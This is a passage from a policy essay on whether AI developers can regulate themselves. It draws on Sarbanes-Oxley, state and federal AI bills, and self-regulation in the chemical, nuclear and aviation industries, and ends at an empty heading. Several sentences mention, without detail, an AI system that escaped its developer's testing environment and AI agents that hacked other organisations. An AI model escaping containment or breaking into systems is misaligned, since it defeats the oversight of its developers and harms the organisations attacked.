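Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, accepted that securities reform tends to follow crashes but drew the opposite conclusion. Investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, so the few well-organised companies that oppose new rules usually win in normal times. A crash briefly gives politicians a reason to organise the investors' side, so a country that refused to legislate after crises might never pass such laws. Coffee also expected industry to weaken the rules once the public lost interest.

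Romano and Coffee could both be right, because a crisis may be a bad time to write a law and also the only time one can pass. That makes work on proposals before a crisis more important, since Congress is likely to use whatever proposals are available.

John Coates of Harvard Law School defended the Act itself. In *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007), he predicted net benefits in the long run, and he considered the new audit board the Act's most important and most promising part. This only partly answers Romano's argument, because she did not assess the audit board. Her four targets were the audit committee rule, the ban on consulting, the loan ban and certification. One can consistently think that Congress was right to end the audit profession's self-regulation and wrong to tell companies how to compose their committees.

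Brown (2006) conceded more in *Criticizing the Critics*, another reply to Romano. He agreed that the Act was unevenly drafted and had received too little scrutiny, but thought it had improved corporate governance anyway. He added that nobody yet had definitive data on whether the benefits of some provisions exceeded their costs.

Researchers did not settle that question over the next decade. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed 120 papers and found that the Act had survived almost intact. Surveys of informed people suggested that it had improved financial reporting. Its direct costs were substantial and fell most heavily on smaller companies, although they declined over time, partly because regulators changed how they applied the rules. By 2013, three-quarters of the companies in a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti were spending less than $1 million a year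 on compliance, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Working?*

These findings do not settle whether the benefits of Sarbanes–Oxley exceeded its costs, because the costs appear in company budgets but the frauds it prevented leave no record. Coates and Srinivasan considered a full numerical comparison a goal that was not yet feasible. Estimating the precise net benefit of an AI safety law will be difficult for the same reason.

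The Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010, a long law on financial regulation, followed a similar course. Congress passed it after the 2008 financial crisis had wiped out savings and jobs on a huge scale and brought down or nearly brought down many large banks. The finance industry then spent years contesting the detailed rules, much as Coffee had predicted. Romano's later *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* treats Dodd–Frank as part of a pattern in which Congress responds to a crisis with ready-made, often ill-fitting solutions that are then very hard to repeal.

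### Four conditions, applied to AI

Four conditions seem to have helped turn the scandals of 2002 into law. Investors had suffered large, measurable losses. The problem had recurred at several companies, so Enron no longer looked like an exception. Congress had a bill nearly ready. And the SEC had held authority over company accounts for decades, so Congress could give it much of the detailed work.

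| Condition | Accounting scandals, July 2002 | AI, November 2023 | AI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, countable losses | Two record bankruptcies; a steep fall in share prices | None outside OpenAI | Break-ins at many organisations, but no agreed total for the damage |
| Repetition across companies | At least five large companies | One company | At least four developers |
| A drafted bill | One through the House, another through a Senate committee | Outlines and early bills, none near a vote | Three detailed proposals, none of them law |
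| An existing regulator | The SEC | None for frontier models | A federal testing centre, but no law that lets it license or block models |

The OpenAI boardroom crisis met none of the four conditions in the United States. In Brussels, however, negotiators had a nearly finished law, so a late argument based on the crisis could have affected the outcome.

The situation in late 2026 is much closer to that of 2002, most clearly in the repetition of incidents. The clearest difference is that few voters have lost their savings. Millions of Americans could see what had happened to their retirement accounts in July 2002, but they would have trouble saying what they lost from the break-in at Hugging Face. The number of organisations that OpenAI warned about its agents doesn't measure the damage either.

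The federal testing centre, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has technical staff who evaluate models, so Congress would not have to start from nothing. But in 2002 the SEC already had rules that companies had to follow. Meanwhile, the White House is acting without a new statute. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

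The list leaves out another difference, the strength of the industry. Auditors had lost most of their influence by July 2002. The large AI companies still have theirs, and several say publicly that they want regulation. Their support could make a law easier to pass, but their influence also gives them more say over its contents than the accountants had.

I would not treat the four conditions as a formula, since they come mainly from one success. California's experience shows that legislators sometimes act without them.

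### The state laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. No AI disaster had happened in between. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Senator Wiener included many of them in the new bill.

SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

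The duty to comply lets the state enforce a company's own safety policy. But the company still writes that policy, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version with an explanation. So Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause would probably have been lawful under SB 53, as long as Anthropic explained it.

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It has much the same structure but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

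CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to write and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation. By June 2026, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counted three state laws that regulate frontier developers and that a federal bill might override.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

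That bill was a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the main requirements. The act would have required the most of the largest developers, and it would still have replaced the states' rules with a national standard.

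By September, the AI bills in Congress had begun to look like the Sarbanes bill in early June 2002. Eleven had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing the leadership for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) described growing pressure to act and little agreement on what to do.

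Three proposals stood out by early December. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would control:

- **FRONTIER**, in Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would check the companies' models. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
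- **MONITOR**, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It also relies on independent organisations for testing.
- **SAFE AI**, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards before the company used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, and CAISI could limit how fast a model's capabilities grew.

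None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the leading bipartisan draft six months earlier would have. After WorldCom, the Senate likewise passed a stricter bill than the House, so a second round of incidents may affect what a law contains as well as its chance of passing.

The SAFE AI draft's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months, a serious weakness given how fast AI changes. The immediate obstacle for all three is that this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats take control in January, according to Hashim and colleagues, and the sponsors could then start again.

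### The reasons sponsors gave

The sponsors mostly cited what AI models had done or could do. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the June draft. When the FRONTIER Act came out in July, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. But Obernolte and Trahan had been negotiating for months by then, so the escape gave them a good argument for a bill they had already planned.

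Jacobs came closest to a general argument about self-governance. "No industry gets to police itself," she said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). She complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models hacked other companies. Schiff also wanted to end self-regulation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he mentioned rogue agents but cited Congress's failure to regulate social media as the precedent.

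The announcements of the FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals do not mention Altman's dismissal in 2023, and the SAFE AI announcement does not mention the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" alongside the summer's incidents. Those accounts are the closest thing to a leadership crisis among the reasons given for legislation.

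Politicians give the reasons they expect to persuade people, so their public statements don't reliably reveal their motives. Still, the sponsors' focus on models rather than leaders fits what a Democratic staffer told Axios in 2023.

A bill may not address the incident its sponsors cite. Romano complained that Congress had used Enron to pass a campaign finance law that had nothing to do with the company's collapse. The AI Kill Switch Act is a milder case. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it just after the OpenAI breach. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). That might be a sensible precaution, but a company cannot use a shutdown to stop an attack it has not noticed, and OpenAI was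 apparently slow to notice this one. Better monitoring and a duty to act on security alerts would address that failure more directly.

The leadership crises may have influenced these bills in a less visible way. In 2002 Levitt had a set of proposals ready from an earlier fight he had lost. Toner was in a similar position after November 2023. Several of the measures she proposed to the Senate in 2024, such as independent audits and clearer liability, now appear in at least one of the federal proposals. Many others had recommended them too, and none of the sponsors is known to have credited her. But if the crisis at OpenAI helped produce a federal law, it probably did so by giving people like Toner a reason to work out proposals and an audience for them well before the incidents of 2026.

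## When self-regulation has worked in other industries

Several American industries have policed themselves, with very different results, so Sara Jacobs's remark that no industry gets to do so isn't quite true. In its early years, a code of conduct in the chemical industry did not make members cut pollution any faster, whereas nuclear plant operators appear to have made one another much safer.

### A chemical code without penalties

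In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most people did not distinguish one company from another. The share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The main trade association responded in 1989 by requiring its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

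The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could satisfy the code on pollution prevention by redesigning a production process, or just by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress every year. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

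King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 of these companies as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The study worked as follows:

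1. Weight each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and add up each facility's emissions.
2. Estimate how much a facility of that size, in that line of business, would normally emit in the same year.
3. Score the facility on the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and average the scores for each company.
4. Compare how much members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect, but it was a weak test because it depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period,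 but non-members accounted for the faster progress after 1990, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to companies outside it.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. If nobody is expelled, a badly run company has a reason to join and can then do as little as it likes. Membership makes it look like the careful companies and may help it defend itself in court after an accident. Lenox (2004) added in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often shares the harm from a failure, so each company is tempted to leave the work to others.

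The evidence supports the second half of this explanation better than the first. Members did pollute more than comparable companies in 1990, but many had not joined for cover, because the trade association required its existing members to adopt the programme or leave. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later. Members may even have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

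By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry had also designed a way to discipline members, and that his later research suggested the changes were helping. He was describing the influence of his own work, but his account suggests that an industry can repair a weak scheme.

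### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 threatened the survival of the American nuclear industry. The industry's operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over 100 interviews, Rees argued that INPO became a major force behind a transformation in nuclear safety.

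The title refers to the operators' shared exposure. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them, so a well-run company had good reason to care about the worst operator's performance. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but INPO had much stronger ways to act on poor performance than the chemical industry did.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like. It keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare. The operators' mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so operators pay more for insurance after a bad inspection.

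INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They quote Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also point out that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, and that regulation limited competition between INPO's members. An operator therefore had little to gain by spending less on safety than the others did.

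Insurance was probably more useful for giving the inspections consequences than as a safeguard in itself. Thomas (2026) observes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that neither insurance nor direct regulation had prevented the Three Mile Island accident. Private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and the government provides further cover.

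The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives INPO less of the credit. It traces whatever safety culture the industry had to protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. It also emphasises the tougher rules and enforcement that followed the accident. Every American operator joined INPO, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with, and INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's.

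### Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners in the United States but delegates part of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and showed how badly this arrangement can fail. The House Transportation Committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's faulty engineering assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

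Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. It added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. The software could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command, but Boeing did not classify it as safety-critical. Good Morning America quoted a House committee's finding that Boeing played down the software to avoid more FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reported that the committee also criticised "conflicted representation", in which the people doing the FAA's work were on Boeing's payroll.

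The FAA still had its own experts, but its managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The agency's head, Stephen Dickson, had earlier denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

Boeing differs from the chemical and nuclear programmes because a government agency had full legal authority throughout. The lesson for AI is that legal authority helps little when the company controls what the regulator learns and the regulator's managers defer to the company. That lesson applies to Dario Amodei's proposal, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as an FAA for AI, a federal agency that could from its first day block a model's release.

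### What AI developers have and lack

The three cases suggest that self-regulation works best in a small group of companies when one company's failure harms them all and none gains much by undercutting the others. It also needs expert inspectors whom the company does not control, a serious penalty, and an independent regulator that will step in. AI developers meet some of these conditions.

Frontier AI companies are few, and Thomas expects an industry body for them to have perhaps a dozen members. An incident at one company can also have some effect on the others, since the break-in at Hugging Face led to demands for rules that would cover every large developer. But a rival's accident could bring an AI company new customers, which was hardly possible for a nuclear operator. Competition is probably the hardest obstacle to self-regulation to remove, and Anthropic cited it when it dropped its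 commitment to pause.

Outside inspectors with the right skills exist, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. AI also has no equivalent of the emissions reports that both members and non-members of Responsible Care had to file. King and Lenox needed those reports to discover how little difference the programme was making.

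Penalties are weaker still. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has no legal authority and cannot make anyone join. The White House accord has no penalties. Even an association that wanted to punish its members might hesitate, because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

The EU and California can impose fines, but no US federal agency has power over AI developers comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has also been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months in the job, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026).

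Insurers are unlikely to fill the gap soon. In cybersecurity, Thomas writes, they failed for decades to make their customers safer, then succeeded mainly by insisting on basic habits such as installing updates promptly. A frontier model's most serious risks are harder to price, and there is no list of basic habits that would deal with them.

### Proposals for a supervised industry body

Several proposals try to supply the missing penalties and regulator without giving the whole job to the government. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Firms must join it to trade securities for customers, and fees from its more than 3,000 members pay for its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can bar them from the business, but the SEC must approve major rule changes and hears appeals. A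 majority of FINRA's directors must be independent of the industry.

The electricity industry, like finance, offers a precedent. After the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, Congress let an association of electricity companies write and enforce mandatory reliability standards under a federal commission's oversight. In 2024 Christopher Covino, writing for CEPA, recommended this arrangement as a model for AI. Audit firms, by contrast, lost most of their power to regulate themselves after Enron collapsed.

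Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, published the most detailed version for AI in Lawfare in April 2026. Under the proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join a self-regulatory organization, which would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. If a model scored above a set level on a test for biological risks, for example, its developer would have to run further tests. The organization could suspend a model released without those tests, and the agency could go to court if the organization failed to act.

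Thomas agrees that a single company cannot restrain itself when its rivals carry on, but argues that a group under binding rules can. A developer that spent longer on testing would lose nothing to its competitors, because they would have to do the same, and the law would protect their cooperation from antitrust suits. This is a good answer to the incentive argument of November 2023, at least among companies that sell in the United States. The rules would have less effect on a model that a foreign government built for its own use.

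Two months later Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper that links to Thomas's article, proposed a similar body called a frontier AI regulatory organization. The organization would have a board of independent directors and industry representatives, and a government agency could veto its decisions. Until the organization developed its own standards, outside auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own safety framework.

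That first stage resembles Responsible Care, because a company with an undemanding framework could pass. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, and companies could respond to the findings before the report became final. Such an audit probably would not have revealed that OpenAI continued testing after two security alerts. Google also wants the reports to stay confidential. INPO's experience suggests that confidential inspections can still be useful if inspectors can report bad results to someone with the power to act on them.

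Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, brought the idea much more attention with his own proposal in July. Under it, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the review could later become a condition of selling them in the United States. Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan and that Altman called it "thoughtful". Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits and a definite timetable for making the rules mandatory.

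### Independent teams inside a company

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) starts from the failure of OpenAI's board but proposes changes at the levels below it. At the time, OpenAI's leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed evidence of dangerous abilities in new models. The group's membership rotated every year, and its members had no special protection against dismissal. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees to tell it whether his products were dangerous.

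Caputo proposes giving safety staff some of the independence that Federal Reserve governors have under American law. The company's board would have to approve their appointments, and the company could not remove them at will. A separate fund would pay for their work, so their jobs would not depend on the company's growth.

This addresses Toner's complaint that directors depended on the chief executive for information. It also addresses a weakness at Boeing, where the people checking the aircraft lacked this separation from the company selling it. If similar protection had covered the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, the company would have had to show cause for removing them, which it might have been able to do, since it says they broke its rules.

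The proposal does not solve enforcement. A company that grants these protections can withdraw them, and a board too weak to keep out a chief executive may also be too weak to protect a safety team from him. Caputo accepts that some external regulation would still be necessary and considers democratic oversight better than any internal arrangement.

### Who would control the industry body

Critics of a FINRA for AI mostly fear that the companies funding the body would control it. FINRA's record gives them some support. Kahn reported that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, it labeled none, though a consulting firm identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. The SEC was supervising FINRA throughout, so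 supervision doesn't fully solve the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would not let AI companies pay for writing the standards, but would let them fund shared testing tools. Companies would commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

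Thomas replies that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment would at least make that influence visible. He also thinks a dozen developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. But each developer would have its own seat on the board, and he does not say that independent directors would outnumber the developers' representatives. He acknowledges that a small membership concentrates power and that the supervising agency would have to be willing to intervene.

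Government control has its own risks. Gadinis prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). Steele thinks self-regulatory organizations could play a narrow role but not replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, 2026).

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in autumn 2026, had no public supervisor. A draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization had stalled over the summer, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The three companies then went ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*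 (2026) reported in September.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of that report, attributes the stalled order to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, which could give the industry better inspectors. But its founders did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models, so its members would still compete with companies that had not accepted its rules.

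## How much can one company's failure show about an industry?

The proposals for a supervised industry body assume that individual AI companies cannot restrain themselves. Much of the public evidence for that assumption comes from OpenAI. Within days of Altman's dismissal, Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, generalized from OpenAI to the whole industry, writing that AI companies "can no longer be trusted to police themselves", according to Fox News.

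Toner and McCauley later argued for generalising from OpenAI on the grounds that it had a better chance of governing itself than any other company. Political scientists would call OpenAI a most-likely case for self-governance. This is the best argument for drawing a conclusion about the whole industry from five days in November 2023, because it holds even if OpenAI was very unusual, provided that it was unusually well equipped to restrain itself.

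### How a single case can count against a theory

In 1975, the political scientist Harry Eckstein considered when a single case could settle whether a theory was right. He set a high standard, requiring that it be "extremely difficult, or clearly petulant" to dismiss the result as a fluke. George and Bennett explain in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison* that Eckstein knew such cases were rare, so he suggested looking for cases in which a theory should easily succeed. If it fails even there, it probably has problems elsewhere.

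Gerring's *Techniques for Choosing Cases* defines a most-likely case as one in which everything except the factor under study points to an outcome that does not occur. Levy's *Case Studies* (2008) calls reasoning from such a case the "inverse Sinatra inference": if I cannot make it there, I cannot make it anywhere.

The Netherlands is a standard example of how a single case can damage a theory. An older theory held that a divided society would be stable only if its divisions cut across one another, so that people who differed in religion, say, often belonged to the same class. Arend Lijphart found that Dutch divisions hardly cut across one another, yet the country had a stable, cooperative democracy. One country was enough because the theory allowed no exceptions.

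Gerring makes this a condition of the method. George and Bennett add that even many cases cannot disprove a claim about what usually happens, though each further failure makes the claim less likely to be true.

Almost all defenders of self-governance say only that it works often enough, or better than the alternatives. These claims allow for some failures, so OpenAI's failure can only make them somewhat less likely. But one clear success would refute the critics who say that no AI company can ever restrain itself. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 might be such a success, so critics are safer claiming that self-governance usually fails under commercial pressure.

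Gerring notes that most methodologists doubt that any single case can be decisive. The political scientist Hertog describes the older grounds for calling a case most likely or least likely as "relatively hazy". This vagueness is a problem when using OpenAI as a case, because people on each side of the self-governance debate can pick the features that suit them.

### Was OpenAI well placed?

On paper, OpenAI had more protection from its owners than most of its rivals did. Its directors could remove the chief executive, its subsidiary's first duty was to the Charter, and Microsoft had no vote on who ran the company. By comparison, shareholders can rewrite Anthropic's trust, and founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

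OpenAI was badly placed in other ways. Its board was small and divided, and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman soon turned against the decision. Employees hoped to sell shares, and Microsoft, the main investor, could offer them all jobs. The directors also gave almost no explanation for the dismissal.

The share sale and Microsoft's position are part of the commercial pressure that self-governance is supposed to withstand, so a test without them would show very little. The divided board and the unexplained decision weaken the test, because a badly prepared board can lose a fight with a popular chief executive even at a charity under no commercial pressure.

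George and Bennett think a failure counts most heavily against a theory when rival theories also predicted success, because the rivals then can't explain the failure. At OpenAI, most of the rival explanations predicted failure. The board could have lost because of money, inexperience or a personal quarrel, and we can't tell from the result which of these mattered most. George and Bennett also warn that an extreme value on one variable does not necessarily make a case a decisive test. The OpenAI board's formal powers were extreme, but they were its main advantage.

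Scholars disagree about whether the structure failed. Hwang and Lund think the staff's revolt corrected a bad decision, as the structure allowed. Levy wants researchers to state in advance what evidence would make them reject a theory, which would have helped here. The nearest thing to a prediction was Altman's remark in June 2023 that the board's ability to fire him was important. The events of November are good evidence against that particular safeguard.

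OpenAI was a good test of whether independent directors can overrule a chief executive, but a board is only one possible source of restraint. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could halt a product without worrying that investors would remove him. A company whose controlling owner wanted restraint might be better placed to achieve it than OpenAI was.

Scott Sagan's study of American nuclear weapons, which George and Bennett describe, is a much better test of this kind. Sagan compared two theories about how well organisations that handle hazardous technology can prevent accidents. One was optimistic, and the other was pessimistic about whether the necessary precautions were even possible. He chose a setting that favoured the optimistic theory, since American leaders gave high priority to avoiding an accidental war, personnel were under military discipline, and there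 was enough money. He examined the near misses, including some during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and concluded that only the pessimistic theory could explain them.

Sagan studied several incidents and had detailed evidence about how each one happened. An equivalent study of AI would follow many safety decisions at a company with a united, competent board and measure how often the company chose safety when it was expensive. Outsiders rarely have the records needed to do this.

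### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below illustrate how much depends on OpenAI's starting position. They are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real values.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a rule for how much new evidence should change a belief. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Gerring quotes an example about a soothsayer who predicts that you will meet a dark stranger. If you do, you learn little about whether the soothsayer can see the future, because you would probably have met one anyway. If the soothsayer also correctly predicted the number of hairs on the stranger's head, you would have to reconsider.

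A reader might start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that self-governance generally fails under commercial pressure. Suppose this reader also estimates that a company in OpenAI's position had a 60 percent chance of a public defeat for its board, like the one in November 2023, if that claim is true, and a 20 percent chance if it is false. The defeat is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so seeing it moves the reader's odds from even to three to one, or 75 percent.

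The argument about most-likely cases is about the 20 percent figure, the chance that the board would lose in a world where self-governance usually works. If OpenAI was well placed to govern itself, that chance should be low. If the board was so divided and unprepared that it could easily have lost anyway, the figure should be higher. At 40 percent, the defeat is only one and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and confidence in the claim rises only to 60 percent.

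| Belief before | Evidence | How much likelier if the claim is true | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Board defeat at a well-placed OpenAI (60% against 20%) | 3 times | 75% |
| 50% | Board defeat at a badly placed OpenAI (60% against 40%) | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 75% | Independent case of equal strength at another company | 3 times | 90% |
| 75% | Second event at OpenAI | 1.2 times | About 78% |

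A second event at the same company adds little evidence about the industry, because the same people and structure could explain both. Some of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 probably left because the board had lost, and they might have done so even if self-governance works well elsewhere. An event at another company is stronger evidence, unless the two share some other cause, such as the same chief executive.

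The result also depends on how likely someone thought the conclusion was beforehand. With the figures for a well-placed OpenAI, someone who began at 20 percent would reach only 43 percent, while someone who began at 80 percent would reach 92 percent. So two reasonable people could agree about everything that happened at OpenAI and still disagree about the industry.

### A case that people noticed because it failed

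These figures are based on the assumption that someone picked OpenAI for study in advance, but people discuss its board so much because the board lost. Directors who quietly persuade a chief executive to postpone a launch do not make the news. Levy calls the general danger selection bias, which arises when researchers choose too many cases from one end of the range of outcomes.

Suppose commentators were watching five similar companies and would have drawn the same lesson from a board's defeat at any of them. If each board has a 60 percent chance of losing when the claim is true and a 20 percent chance when it is false, the chance that at least one loses is about 99 percent if the claim is true and 67 percent if it is false. Learning only that at least one board lost would then raise belief in the claim from 50 to about 60 percent, instead of 75.

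If the other four boards had faced similar fights and won, the evidence would favour self-governance, and belief in the claim would fall to about 16 percent. But as far as the public knows, most boards at AI companies have never faced such a fight, so we can't count them as successes.

Selection bias matters less if we use the case to learn how boards lose rather than how often. Levy reports that qualitative researchers do not consider this bias a problem for process tracing, which follows the steps from cause to effect within a single case. OpenAI's crisis suits this method because the steps from the dismissal to the staff's threat and Microsoft's offer are fairly well documented. However, this may be a different project from treating OpenAI as a most-likely case. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing describes a paper in which Beach and Pedersen argue that process tracing does not make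 sense with most-likely cases.

### Google's advisers and researchers

Evidence from other companies would help, and some of it predates OpenAI's crisis. In 2019 Google asked eight outsiders to join a council to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and bias in algorithms. Within a week one had declined, and Google's staff had started a petition against another, according to Time. In a 4 April update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google wrote that it was ending the council and that the council could not "function as we wanted".

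This episode adds almost nothing to the argument about commercial pressure. The council could only give advice, and the staff's objections to one member had little to do with profit. But it does show how easily a company can abolish a body it appointed.

The council was supposed to help Google apply the AI principles it had adopted in 2018 after employees rebelled over a Pentagon contract. Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees had made a company with ordinary shareholders give up business on principle, which is some evidence that self-governance can work. The episode also counts against Hwang and Lund's suggestion that staff can defend a purpose more effectively in organizations without shareholders.

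The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, are more useful to critics. In December 2020 Gebru and Google fell out over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and argued that it ignored relevant research. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

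Language models were already important to Google's business, so it had a commercial reason to dislike the paper. Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell under different leaders and well before OpenAI's crisis, which makes the dismissals about as independent as evidence in this industry gets. But the motives remain in dispute. The same is true of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in 2026, also over the handling of information. Google had no charter or special board to protect Gebru and Mitchell, so their dismissals cannot show whether such protections would have worked.

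### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

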